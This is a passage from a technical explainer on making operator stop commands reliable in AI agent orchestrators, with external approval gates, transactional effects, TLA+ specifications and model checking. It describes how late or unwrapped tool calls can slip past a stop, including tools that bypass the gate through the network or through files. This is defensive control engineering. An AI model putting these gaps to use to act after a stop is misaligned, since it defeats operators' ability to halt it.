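The deduplication works only if a repeated action keeps the same key and different actions get different keys. A developer can name the action, for example "price email to Carla", or compute the key from the tool's arguments. Either key stays the same when a framework replays the same code. But if the model writes the email again with one word changed, a key computed from the arguments also changes, and Carla would get two emails. Khan describes key mistakes as safe because the gate still never releases one pair twice, but that guarantee doesn't prevent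 this duplicate. The opposite mistake, using one key for two different emails, blocks the second and is easier to notice.

### What happens when the gate fails

A fence that exists only in memory disappears when the gate crashes. In its durable mode, SoundGate writes each release, rejection and cancellation to a log on disk before it answers. After a crash, it reads the whole log before it accepts new requests. It skips a final entry that the crash cut short, since it had never confirmed that entry. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate won't start, because it could otherwise lose the record of a stop. The gate doesn't save held effects, so a tool has to submit them again after a restart.

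If a wrapper can't reach the gate, it must block the effect. Khan tested this by never starting the gate and by killing it during a session, and in both cases the next effect did not run. After a restart, the gate still blocked a repeat of an effect it had released before the crash. A gate outage also halts healthy work, as with OpenAI's Control Room. An absent approver can also stall work, since a held email can wait forever. Khan's answer is a timer that rejects the email after a set time.

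### Why an approval needs a separate decision point

Khan also argues that any framework with parallel branches faces a choice among three outcomes. The argument makes two assumptions:

- **A1:** Two or more branches of one step can run at the same time, and each can commit its effects independently.
- **A2:** An approval gate suspends only its own branch, and no decision can arrive until the step returns control to the program that called it.

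Suppose Carla's email waits for approval while a payment runs on a parallel branch. The payment can reach its commit point before anyone has decided, and the framework has only three ways to handle this. It can let the payment leak, meaning that it commits before the decision. It can make the payment wait as part of the step's own schedule, which serialises the branches that have effects and loses some parallelism. Or it can route each effect through a separate decision point outside the schedule, which holds the payment until a decision arrives.

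Khan presents this as a map of the design choices, not a proof that frameworks can't work. Serialising is reasonable when effects are rare, and reads could continue because only the branches with effects have to wait. The decision point can also be inside the framework. The argument shows that a framework needs a decision point if it keeps its parallel effects, but gives no reason to run it as a separate program.

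### One unwrapped tool defeats the gate

SoundGate's guarantees hold only if every effect passes through the gate, a requirement called complete mediation. If a developer adds a payment tool and forgets the wrapper, the tool bypasses the gate and can charge a customer after a stop without warning. Khan provides a program that searches source code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls constructed at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

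Network confinement turns the silent mistake of leaving a tool unwrapped into a visible error. Khan ran tools in a Linux network namespace, an isolated network environment where they could reach only the gate. When an unwrapped tool tried to connect to an outside server, Linux refused with "Network is unreachable". All five Python frameworks passed their gate tests in this environment. A second method uses Linux kernel rules to block every network address except the gate's, without a separate namespace.

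The same confinement blocks access to the mail server, so a wrapped tool can't send Carla's email directly even after the gate releases it. A real deployment would need a program outside the confined area, such as a proxy beside the gate, to send released messages. Khan's confined tests didn't need an outside service, so they don't show how well this would work.

A tool can also act without using the network, for example by writing to a file that another program reads. Khan tested three such routes. All three worked for an unconfined tool, and a stricter set of Linux system rules blocked them all. These protections are specific to Linux. Airlock instead never gives agents the credentials for the devices, so an agent that tries to go around the host's program cannot log in.

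### What the gate costs

Khan measured SoundGate on one workstation, and the cost depends mainly on how the program communicates and stores its records.

| Setting | Median delay | Admissions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Local round trip, records in memory | 53 microseconds | About 17,000 |
| Records on disk, one client | 9.7 milliseconds | 124 |
| Records on disk, 128 clients | 6.9 milliseconds | 11,984 |
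| Three copies of the gate on one machine, one client | 0.42 milliseconds | 1,019 |
| Three copies with a simulated 10-millisecond network round trip, one client | 21.5 milliseconds | 26 |

The 53 microseconds would add about 0.03 percent to a payment that takes 200 milliseconds. The gate reaches nearly 12,000 durable admissions per second only with many simultaneous clients, because it saves a batch of decisions with each write to disk. A single agent gets only 124 per second, still far more than most agents need. Keeping three copies protects against the loss of one. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused a repeated effect.

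Khan also ran 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench with the gate and 20 without it. The gate allowed all 20 writes that agents submitted, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, including an automatic approval. The median episode took about 37 seconds either way. Task scores differed in eight pairs of episodes, and the version without the gate scored higher in five of them. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect on task success.

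When Khan added the gate to the live test described earlier, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. Every consequential effect in those runs went through a wrapper, so the result supports the gate's logic but is little evidence of how often a real company would leave a tool unwrapped.

### Atomix delays or undoes effects

SoundGate can block the database update after Ada has received her email, which leaves the company's records wrong. Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, treats related effects as one transaction that either commits or aborts. It handles each effect according to whether someone can undo it:

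- **Reversible effects**, such as a refundable booking, happen immediately. If the transaction aborts, Atomix runs an action that undoes them.
- **Bufferable effects**, such as a local file change, wait until the transaction commits.
- **Irreversible effects**, such as an email, also wait, and the agent receives only a notice that the call is in a queue.

In the example, Atomix could make the database update immediately and hold the three emails. If a stop then aborted the transaction, Atomix would reverse the update and discard the unsent emails.

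Before committing, the orchestrator seals the transaction so that no more reads or effects can join it. It can seal the transaction only when every call in flight has returned, recorded its effect or stopped. Atomix then checks that no earlier work on the same resources remains. Each transaction T has a position in time, e(T), and each resource r has a marker, frontier(r), which the orchestrator advances as earlier work finishes. T may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource it has read or changed. A hung agent can delay the commit until the orchestrator times it out.

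Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which an email should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or timed out. Atomix sent none of these emails. A system that undoes effects after a failure sent 400, because a sent email can't be undone, and one that restores a saved state and tries again sent 200. Every system delivered all 500 valid emails. Two other designs also sent no invalid emails, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The tests didn't include an operator's stop, although a stop could trigger the same abort as a failure.

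Atomix adds about eight microseconds per step, but the larger burden is the information developers must supply about every tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled an irreversible effect, it leaked in 17 of 200 trials. An agent also can't use the result of a delayed call, such as a payment confirmation, until the transaction commits. Other people may see a reversible booking before Atomix cancels it. If a transaction contains three emails and the second one fails, Atomix can't recall the first. Like SoundGate, it can't control calls that bypass it.

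### Inside the framework or outside it?

The main advantage of an external gate is that a company can add it without waiting for framework developers. One gate can cover several frameworks and stay in place when they change. Khan also argues that a fix inside a framework inherits the scheduler that caused the race, but this argument is weaker because his own analysis allows a sound decision point inside the framework. Three of the frameworks he tested also avoid repeating completed work in his resume test on their own.

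A gate doesn't stop the orchestrator from dispatching calls or sending more requests to the model, so a stopped run can keep using computing time. It also can't interrupt a blocking tool or free a caller that is waiting for one. When Khan added SoundGate to CrewAI, the gate blocked the late effect, but the caller still waited past its deadline, a problem that only the framework or the tool can fix.

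The two approaches work best together. The stop handler can take these steps:

1. Cancel the run at the gate, which then refuses any new submission.
2. Set the halt flag, cancel the retry timers and delete the run's queued jobs.
3. Ask running tools to stop, and kill their processes after a grace period.
4. Wait for the effects that the gate had already released, then acknowledge the stop or report which effects remain uncertain.

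The gate shortens the last step because the orchestrator no longer has to wait for every call in flight. A hung tool that hasn't yet requested a release can't delay the acknowledgement, because the gate will reject whatever the tool submits later.

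## How does a model checker find a bad ordering that tests miss?

A stop handler that follows these steps can still have two lines in the wrong order. An ordinary test may never reveal the mistake, because some interleavings are far rarer than others under normal timing.

### How many test runs would it take?

Suppose a run lasts 10 seconds and contains one 2-millisecond gap between checking the halt flag and dispatching the tool call. If a stop arrives at a random moment, it lands in the gap with probability 0.002 / 10, or 0.0002. The chance of hitting the gap at least once in N runs is 1 − 0.9998^N, which reaches 95 percent at about 15,000 runs. Running them one after another would take almost 42 hours.

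A short series of passing runs is weak evidence that a stop command works reliably. Joshi recommends repeating a stop thirty times in each of two risky phases, while an approval request is open and while a slow hook (a small program that the harness starts at fixed points) is running. If all thirty runs pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent, because a fault with that rate would cause no failures in 0.905^30, or 5 percent, of such series. Thirty randomly timed stops would miss the 2-millisecond gap 99.4 percent of the time.

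Aiming the stop at a particular phase, as Joshi does, makes a hit more likely. If the tester places the stop at random within the right tenth of a second, the probability of a hit rises to 0.02, and about 150 runs are enough. But the tester has to know roughly where the fault is.

### Choosing the order at random

A tester can also control the order of steps directly instead of leaving it to the clock. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), present a method called probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT. It runs the real program but lets only one thread proceed at a time:

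1. PCT gives each thread a random priority.
2. At every step, it runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked, for example by a lock.
3. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it drops the running thread to a priority below all the starting ones.

If the program has at most n threads and takes at most k steps, each run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least 1/(n × k^(d−1)). A bug's depth is the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. A late dispatch has depth 2, because the check must come before the stop sets the flag and the dispatch must come after.

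The earlier one-worker program, with two threads and five steps, shows where the formula comes from. PCT produces a late dispatch if the worker starts with the higher priority (probability 1/2) and its priority drops directly after the check (probability 1/5). The handler then sets the flag and acknowledges the stop before the worker resumes and dispatches. This ordering has probability 1/10, which equals the guaranteed minimum. PCT finds a late effect twice as often, because a drop directly after the dispatch also causes one.

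With four workers and a stop handler, n is 5 and k is 14, so each run finds the late dispatch with probability at least 1/70. About 210 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding it. The formula doesn't include the length of the gap, so the number of runs is the same whether the gap lasts 2 milliseconds or 2 microseconds.

Real programs take many more steps, which weakens the guarantee, so Burckhardt and colleagues count only operations through which threads can affect one another, such as taking a lock. They also compared PCT with stress testing, which repeats a test under heavy load, and with inserting random delays. The figures below are the probabilities of finding a known depth-2 bug in one run.

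| Program | Stress testing | Random delays | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBZIP2, a parallel compression tool | 0 | 0 | 0.701 | 0.0001 |
| A work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Dryad, a component for distributed computing | 0 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.00002 |

A million stress runs of each program found none of these bugs. PCT usually finds a bug with much higher probability than it guarantees, because there are often several ways to trigger the same bug. The PBZIP2 bug resembles a badly timed stop, since the main thread frees a lock's memory and prepares to exit while another thread still has to release that lock.

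Programmers still use PCT, and newer tools choose more precisely where it changes thread priorities. *XRust* (2026), a tool for finding races in Linux drivers, concentrates these changes right after a thread reads a value that another thread could make stale. In an orchestrator, that would be right after a worker reads the halt flag.

*Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applied several random schedulers to 2,664 existing tests from three large Java projects and found 18 bugs. One was in the shutdown code of Kafka Streams, a data-processing library. The `close` method checked whether the stream had already closed and then changed its state, but another thread could finish closing it between those two steps. The bug had gone unnoticed for about four years, although the developers already had tests that could trigger it. Only one scheduler, partial-order sampling, found it within the ten-minute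 limit.

Fray cannot interleave coroutines that share a single thread, so it would miss races between async tools on one event loop. It also doesn't hold timers to their stated durations, so a ten-second sleep may end before another thread has taken a single step. Java allows such a schedule, but developers sometimes decline to fix bugs that depend on one. Random scheduling only samples the possible orders, so a bad one may exist even if every run passes.

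### Why there are fewer states than orderings

Trying every ordering soon becomes impossible as the number of calls grows. If each of m calls takes three steps (check, dispatch and commit) and the stop takes two, the number of orderings is (3m + 2)! / (6^m × 2). The numerator counts every arrangement of the steps, and dividing by the denominator removes those that put one call's steps, or the stop's two steps, in the wrong order. The formula somewhat overstates the number of distinct runs because it counts three steps even for a call that the worker would refuse after its check.

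A model checker avoids most of this work by exploring states, each of which is a complete set of values for the model's variables. In a small model of the stop race, each call has five possible positions: waiting, checked, running, done or refused. The stop has three: not ordered, flag set or acknowledged. A single bit records whether any effect has come after the acknowledgement. A model with m calls therefore has at most 5^m × 3 × 2 states.

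| Calls | Orderings | States, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 560 | 150 |
| 3 | 92,400 | 750 |
| 4 | 33,633,600 | 3,750 |
| 10 | about 2 × 10^27 | 58,593,750 |

Many orderings lead to the same state. Checking Ada's email and then Ben's leaves the model in the same state as checking Ben's and then Ada's. What can happen next depends only on the current state, so the checker needs to explore each state only once, however many orderings lead to it. With four calls, the first two steps can happen in 25 ways but lead to only 19 different states.

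The checker must still distinguish some orders. If the worker runs its check on Ada's email before the stop sets the flag, the email can go out, but if it runs the check afterwards, it refuses to send the email. These orders produce different states because the position of Ada's email differs. The checker also needs the extra bit to distinguish orders, because without it a run in which an email went out just before the acknowledgement could end in the same state as one in which it went out just after.

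The number of states also grows exponentially, which engineers call state explosion. Each additional call multiplies the maximum number of states by five, so exploring states only postpones the problem.

### The stop race in TLA+

TLA+ describes a system by its variables, its starting state and the steps it can take. The specification below models tool calls that go through a check, a dispatch and a commit while a stop command arrives. Its traces and state counts come from reasoning by hand, not from running a tool.

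```
---- MODULE StopRace ----
CONSTANT Calls
VARIABLES status, stop, late
vars == <<status, stop, late>>

Init ==
    /\ status = [c \in Calls |-> "waiting"]
    /\ stop = "no"
    /\ late = FALSE
```

The first line names the module. `Calls` is the set of tool calls, which the user specifies before a check, for example as the three emails and the database update. The variable `status` holds the position of each call, `stop` holds the position of the stop command, and `late` is the bit that records a late effect. The symbol `==` means "is defined as", so `vars` is a short name for the three variables.

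`Init` describes the starting state, and `/\` means "and". The expression in square brackets gives every call `c` in `Calls` the value "waiting". Nobody has ordered a stop, and no effect has come late.

The next part contains the three steps of a call.

```
Check(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "waiting"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] =
                    IF stop = "no" THEN "checked" ELSE "refused"]
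    /\ UNCHANGED <<stop, late>>

Dispatch(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "checked"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] = "running"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<stop, late>>

Commit(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "running"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] = "done"]
    /\ late' = (late \/ stop = "acked")
    /\ UNCHANGED stop
```

Each definition is an action, a formula that relates the state before a step to the state after it. A plain name such as `status` is the value before the step, and a primed name such as `status'` is the value after it. The first line of each action is a condition for taking the step, so `Dispatch(c)` is possible only if the call has passed its check.

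The second line changes the position of that call. `![c]` picks out the entry to change, and `EXCEPT` keeps the old values for every other call. In `Check`, the call becomes "checked" if nobody has ordered a stop and "refused" otherwise. `UNCHANGED` keeps the listed variables as they were.

`Commit` has one extra line, in which `\/` means "or". After the step, `late` is true if it was already true or if the stop has been acknowledged. Once a late effect makes `late` true, it stays true.

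Each action is a single indivisible step. The specification separates `Check` from `Dispatch` because another thread can run between them in the program. Combining them into one action would exclude that race from the specification.

The remaining lines describe the stop command and put the pieces together.

```
SetStop ==
    /\ stop = "no"
    /\ stop' = "set"
    /\ UNCHANGED <<status, late>>

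Ack ==
    /\ stop = "set"
    /\ stop' = "acked"
    /\ UNCHANGED <<status, late>>

Next ==
    \/ \E c \in Calls : Check(c) \/ Dispatch(c) \/ Commit(c)
    \/ SetStop
    \/ Ack

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NoLateEffect == ~late
====
```

`SetStop` sets the halt flag, and `Ack` tells the operator that the run has stopped. Neither changes any call. `Next` lists every step the system can take, whether by some call (`\E` means "there exists") or by the stop command. It gives no step priority, so the specification allows every interleaving.

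`Spec` defines the whole system. The system starts as `Init` describes, and every later step either follows `Next` or leaves all three variables unchanged. The `[]` in front means "always". `NoLateEffect` is the invariant to check, and `~` means "not". The row of equals signs closes the module.

### The shortest route to a late effect

TLC, the model checker most often used with TLA+, explores these states in layers. According to *TLC Model Checker*, an overview based on a thesis by Markus Kuppe, TLC keeps a queue of unexplored states and a set of those it has seen. It takes a state from the queue, works out every possible next state, checks the new ones against the invariant and adds them to the queue. It also records how it first reached each state, so it can trace the path back to the start if the invariant fails.

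This method, called breadth-first search, examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. The first violation it finds therefore has the shortest possible trace, as *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024) notes. If TLC uses several threads to save time, the trace may be slightly longer. To save memory, TLC stores a short numerical fingerprint of each state it has seen, so there is a tiny chance that it mistakes a new state for an old one.

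For `StopRace`, a shortest trace has five steps. Here Carla's email takes the steps, and the other calls stay in the waiting position.

| Step | Carla's email | `stop` | `late` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | waiting | no | false |
| `Check` | checked | no | false |
| `SetStop` | checked | set | false |
| `Ack` | checked | acked | false |
| `Dispatch` | running | acked | false |
| `Commit` | done | acked | true |

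No shorter trace exists, because a late effect requires all three email steps and both stop steps. Two other traces have the same length. The dispatch comes before the flag in one and between the flag and the acknowledgement in the other. TLC would print whichever of the three it reached first.

If the program did not stop at this violation, it would find 1,875 reachable states for four calls, half of the 3,750 possible combinations. The rest can't occur; for example, a worker can't refuse a call before anyone orders a stop. A user would also need to switch off TLC's deadlock check, because it reports a finished run, which has no next step, as an error.

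### Repairing the specification

The lock described earlier makes the check and the dispatch one step. In the specification, a single action replaces `Check` and `Dispatch`, and `Next` uses it instead of them:

```
Start(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "waiting"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] =
                    IF stop = "no" THEN "running" ELSE "refused"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<stop, late>>
```

`NoLateEffect` still fails, now in four steps: `Start`, `SetStop`, `Ack`, `Commit`. The lock doesn't make the acknowledgement wait for a running call.

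Suppose a programmer instead keeps `Check` and `Dispatch` separate and adds draining, so that the stop handler waits for running calls:

```
Ack ==
    /\ stop = "set"
    /\ \A c \in Calls : status[c] # "running"
    /\ stop' = "acked"
    /\ UNCHANGED <<status, late>>
```

The new line requires every call (`\A`) to have a status other than (`#`) "running". This rules out two of the three shortest traces but not the one in the table. In that trace, Carla's email is "checked" when `Ack` happens, so a count of running calls doesn't include it.

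`NoLateEffect` holds when `Start` and the draining `Ack` are used together. A short argument establishes this for any number of calls. It uses a stronger statement than the invariant itself:

```
Ind ==
    /\ ~late
    /\ stop = "acked" => \A c \in Calls : status[c] # "running"
```

The second line means that once the stop handler has acknowledged the stop, no call is running. `Ind` is true at the start, and no action can make it false:

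- `Start` makes a call run only if nobody has ordered a stop, so it can't do so after the acknowledgement.
- `Commit` needs a running call. According to `Ind`, there is none after the acknowledgement, so `late` stays false.
- `SetStop` changes `stop` only from "no" to "set".
- `Ack` is possible only if no call is running.

An inductive invariant is a statement that holds at the start and, whenever it holds, still holds after the next step. `NoLateEffect` isn't inductive by itself. It is true in a state where the stop has been acknowledged, an email is running and no late effect has occurred yet, but the next `Commit` makes it false. The second line of `Ind` gives the reason the repaired system can never reach such a state. With four calls, the repaired specification has 418 reachable states, and `late` is false in all of them.

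Each stop property needs its own invariant. Another repair keeps `Check` and `Dispatch` separate but makes `Ack` wait for checked calls as well as running ones. No effect can then come late, so `NoLateEffect` holds, but a worker can still dispatch a checked call after the flag is set, which violates the other property of a sound stop. To detect this, the specification needs a second bit that `Dispatch` sets when `stop` is no longer "no". The shortest failure is then `Check`, `SetStop`, `Dispatch`.

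TLC normally stops at the first violation, so when one run checks both invariants, a violation of one can hide a violation of the other. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a study of protocols for AI agents, avoids this by running TLC separately for each invariant, so that each violation gets its own trace.

### A retry brings the failure back

Now suppose another programmer adds retries to the repaired design. A running call can fail, and a failed call can run again:

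```
Fail(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "running"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] = "failed"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<stop, late>>

Retry(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "failed"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] = "running"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<stop, late>>
```

With these actions added to `Next`, `NoLateEffect` fails in six steps: `Start`, `Fail`, `SetStop`, `Ack`, `Retry`, `Commit`. This is what happened to Ben's email in the earlier timeline. `Start` and `Ack` haven't changed, and each still works as intended. The argument for `Ind` no longer holds, because the new `Retry` action can make a call run after the acknowledgement.

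The repair is to make `Retry` read the flag in the same step, just as `Start` does:

```
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] =
                    IF stop = "no" THEN "running" ELSE "refused"]
```

Every action then preserves `Ind` again. A programmer could instead make `Ack` wait for failed calls too, which would also prevent late effects. But the orchestrator would keep dispatching retries after the stop, and the acknowledgement would have to wait for them.

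A written specification helps most when the design changes, such as when retries are added. Tests written before the retries existed probably wouldn't cover pressing Stop during a retry wait. TLC would need no new test, because it would check the same invariant in every state that the new actions make reachable.

### Will the stop ever finish?

An orchestrator that never acknowledges a stop satisfies `NoLateEffect`, so the specification also needs a liveness property:

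```
StopCompletes == (stop = "set") ~> (stop = "acked")
```

The symbol `~>` means "leads to", so this property requires that an acknowledgement eventually follow whenever the flag is set. It fails even in the repaired specification because `Spec` allows stuttering steps, which change nothing. The system can therefore set the flag and then do nothing forever. According to Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a TLA+ specification allows the system to crash at the worst possible time unless the author rules that out.

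A fairness assumption rules it out. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines weak fairness of an action to mean that if the action stays possible from some point on, it must eventually happen. The TLA+ notation for this is `WF`.

Weak fairness of `Ack` alone isn't enough. If Carla's email keeps running forever, `Ack` never becomes possible, so the assumption doesn't require it to happen. Every running call must also finish:

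```
FairSpec ==
    /\ Spec
    /\ WF_vars(Ack)
    /\ \A c \in Calls : WF_vars(Commit(c))
```

`StopCompletes` holds under `FairSpec`. Once the flag is set, no new call can start running. Each call already running stays able to commit until it commits or fails, so the number of running calls falls to zero. `Ack` then becomes possible and stays possible, so it must happen. `SetStop` needs no fairness assumption, because no one has to press Stop.

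The fairness assumption about `Commit` means that no real tool hangs forever. A model checker can't confirm this. It can only show that the stop will finish if the assumption is true. If an orchestrator's tools do hang, its specification needs another action, such as killing the tool's process, and the fairness assumption would then apply to the kill instead.

Retries can require an even stronger assumption. In the version where `Ack` waits for failed calls and `Retry` ignores the flag, a call could fail and restart forever. Weak fairness of `Commit` doesn't prevent this, because `Commit` becomes impossible each time the call fails. Strong fairness would, because it requires an action to happen if it becomes possible infinitely often. But using strong fairness here means assuming that a mail server that keeps rejecting a message will eventually accept it.

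Fairness assumptions can't hide a safety failure in this specification. Lamport shows that when they apply to actions already in `Next`, they never exclude any finite sequence of steps. A trace that ends in a late effect is finite, so these assumptions don't rule it out.

Specification writers easily forget fairness. Phoenix's *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration* gives a sample specification of an orchestrator that delegates tasks to agents, retries failures and hands the hardest cases to a person. It includes the property that the orchestrator always terminates, but its `Spec` has no fairness assumption. The property fails at once because the specification allows the orchestrator to stay in its starting state forever.

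### What TLC, Apalache and TLAPS each establish

TLA+ has three main verification tools. A clean result from each would establish something different about the repaired stop specification, as described below.

| Tool | How it works | What a clean result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| TLC | Visits every reachable state | No late effect with the chosen calls, for example four |
| Apalache | Turns the specification into logical constraints for an automatic solver | No late effect within a chosen number of steps, or in runs of any length if it confirms that `Ind` is inductive, again with the chosen calls |
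| TLAPS | Checks a proof that a person has written | No late effect with any number of calls |

In *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta*, Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022) compared the tools on Safra's termination-detection algorithm, the token ring described earlier. With three machines and limits on the counters, TLC found 1.3 million states in 42 seconds. With four machines, it found 219 million in about 50 minutes. Konnov and his colleagues considered checking six machines hopeless.

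Those limits matter because some faults appear only in larger systems. Konnov and colleagues planted an error in which the token took the colour of each machine it visited and forgot any earlier black mark. The faulty version still worked correctly with up to three machines, so TLC found the error only with four or more.

When a model is too large to explore fully, TLC can follow random paths through it. Konnov and colleagues tried this on six planted errors with seven machines, and for each error most runs of two to three seconds found a violation. Like random testing, this method can miss a bad ordering, but following a path through a model takes far less time than running a real orchestrator that waits for mail servers.

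Apalache works best with inductive invariants because it only has to consider one step at a time. It confirmed an inductive invariant for a simpler description of termination detection with 100 machines in 20 seconds. For the same description with only six machines and at most three pending messages per machine, TLC had to visit 262,145 states.

The hard part is finding the invariant. `Ind` needed one extra line, but Safra's algorithm needs a much longer statement about counters, colours and the token's position. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses language models, TLC and Apalache to help find such statements.

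TLAPS removes the limit on the number of machines but needs the most human work. One person proved the main invariant for Safra's algorithm in a day, using about 230 lines, and the proof that the algorithm eventually detects termination took another 245 lines. Konnov and colleagues also assumed some elementary facts about sums because TLAPS had no library for these at the time.

They recommend starting with TLC on a small instance, since most errors show up there, and using Apalache once there is a candidate inductive invariant. They would write a proof only when neither tool finds any more errors and the system justifies the effort. For the stop specification, a proof would take modest effort because the argument for `Ind` already contains its main steps.

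## What has model checking found in agent runtimes?

Engineers used model checking on cloud services before language-model agents existed. In 2026, researchers checked a gate that enforces stops, a tool that interrupts stuck commands, and the rules agents follow to share locks and pass messages. Only the model of the gate, Khan's SoundGate, includes an operator's stop. The other studies concern different concurrency faults, although a careless stop could cause some of the same failures.

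### A 35-step bug at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) began using formal specifications in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes what its engineers found. The article also appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2015 as *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*.

One case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed its replication, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. Engineers had also run long stress tests on real hardware, and Rath had written informal proofs that exposed several early bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker TLC, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries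 interleaved with other work. The shortest trace containing the bug had 35 steps.

A trace of that length is very hard to hit by chance. A system with only two possible next steps at each point has about 34 billion sequences of 35 steps. The late effects in the `StopRace` specification needed only four to six steps, but that specification leaves out crashes, shared queues and outdated copies of the flag. Any of these could make the shortest trace longer. Newcombe and colleagues warn against dismissing such traces as too unlikely to matter, because AWS has seen many combinations of events in its running services that were at least as complicated.

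Two of AWS's smaller results are also relevant to repairing a stop command. In S3, AWS's storage service, model checking found a bug in the code that redistributes data in the background, and then another in the first proposed fix. In an internal lock manager, model checking missed a liveness bug because the engineers had checked only safety properties.

By 2014, AWS had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and new users were getting useful results within two to three weeks. Newcombe and colleagues are sure they would not have found some of the bugs any other way. They were promoting TLA+ inside the company, so their judgement deserves some caution, but the DynamoDB case supports it well because Rath had tried the main alternatives first.

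### SoundGate's model of a stop

Khan's specification of SoundGate models the gate's decisions but not the tools themselves. At each step, a tool submits an effect, a person approves or rejects one, an operator cancels a run, or the framework closes a run that has finished. Closing a run lets the gate delete its records of the run's individual effects and keep only a marker, which is enough to refuse anything the run submits later. Each operation is a single step because the gate handles operations one at a time under a lock.

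TLC checked an invariant with three parts:

- The gate has never recorded the same effect as both released and rejected.
- If an effect is waiting for a decision, the gate has neither released nor rejected it.
- A closed run has no remaining records of individual effects.

Khan derives the gate's four guarantees, including the fence on cancelled runs, from this invariant and the rules for each operation. TLC checked the final design at three sizes and found no violation. A key here identifies one effect within a run.

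| Runs | Keys | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 |

The largest search took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. TLC estimated a 0.18 percent chance that the search had skipped a new state because its fingerprint matched that of an earlier one.

These totals are powers of the number of states a single run can be in. With three keys, an open run can be in 4³ = 64 states, because each effect is new, held, released or rejected. A cancelled run can be in 3³ = 27 states, because cancelling drops every held effect. A closed run appears to add two more, depending on whether anyone also cancelled it. That makes 93 states per run, and the two larger totals in the table are 93³ and 93⁴. With two keys, the same sum gives 27 states per run, and 27² is 729.

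The pattern means that no run in the final design limits what another run can do. The largest search, with 75 million states, therefore mostly covers more combinations of independent runs and adds less evidence than its size suggests. Including a second run mattered much more, because a model with a single run cannot show a rejection in one run blocking an email in another.

Khan also used TLAPS to prove that the invariant holds for any number of runs and keys. The proof consists of 68 obligations, which are small claims for an automatic prover, and TLAPS confirmed all of them. Since the TLC and TLAPS results are based on the same specification, neither would cover an event that the specification leaves out.

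### Two defects in the gate

Earlier versions of SoundGate had at least two defects in the rules for admitting effects. Khan found the first with a program that generated random sequences of operations. It could send Carla's email twice:

1. A tool submits the email as needing approval, and the gate holds it.
2. The tool submits the same email again, this time marked as not needing approval. The gate releases it but keeps the old held entry.
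3. A person approves the held entry, and the gate releases the email again.

This sequence sends the email twice, the first time before anyone has approved it. In the repaired gate, an effect on hold stays on hold when a tool submits it again.

TLC found the second defect, which takes only two steps to trigger. A tool submits an email that needs no approval, and the gate releases it. When a rejection for the same email then arrives, the gate records the email as rejected too, which breaks the first part of the invariant. Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, independently flagged the same step. The repaired gate treats any decision about a released effect as a duplicate and refuses it.

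The late rejection probably would not have caused a second email, because the gate checks whether it has released an effect before it checks for a rejection. The contradictory record is dangerous because an operator who looked only at the list of rejected effects would conclude that Carla had received nothing.

Random testing could easily have produced those two steps too. It may have missed the problem because the test program didn't check whether an effect appeared in both lists, a check Khan added afterwards. TLC's advantage here came from a precise invariant and an odd input, a rejection for something nobody was holding, rather than from the length of the trace.

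Both defects occur when operations arrive one after another, and neither involves a cancellation, so neither is a race between a stop and a tool call. The published account therefore supports SoundGate's cancellation rule but doesn't describe a stop race found by model checking. The total number of defects is unclear because another passage in the study describes two different ones. In one, reusing a key in a second run interfered with the first run, and in the other, the gate deleted old records in the wrong order.

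### Does the program match the model?

TLC checked a model of the gate, and the Rust program could still differ from it. Khan tested for differences by turning the model's rules into a second program and giving both programs the same random operations. The test compared their answers and stored records after each operation and found no differences in 12 million operations across 200,000 sequences. It used eight runs and six keys so that the same effects often came up again.

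There were no disagreements in 12 million operations, so the true disagreement rate is below about one in four million with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only to operations chosen in the same random way, so a pattern that the generator rarely produces could still reveal a difference.

Khan also compared the programs exhaustively with two runs and two keys. There are 20 possible operations: eight ways to submit an effect, eight decisions, two cancellations and two closures. Trying all 20 from each of the 729 states gave 14,580 cases, and the programs agreed in every one.

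To test whether the exhaustive comparison would detect a faulty gate, Khan planted five faults in the Rust code, one at a time. The comparison caught four. The fifth weakened a check that should block decisions about a held effect when someone has cancelled the run. This fault stays hidden when operations happen in sequence, because cancelling the run drops its held effects. A later approval then has nothing to release and never reaches the weakened check.

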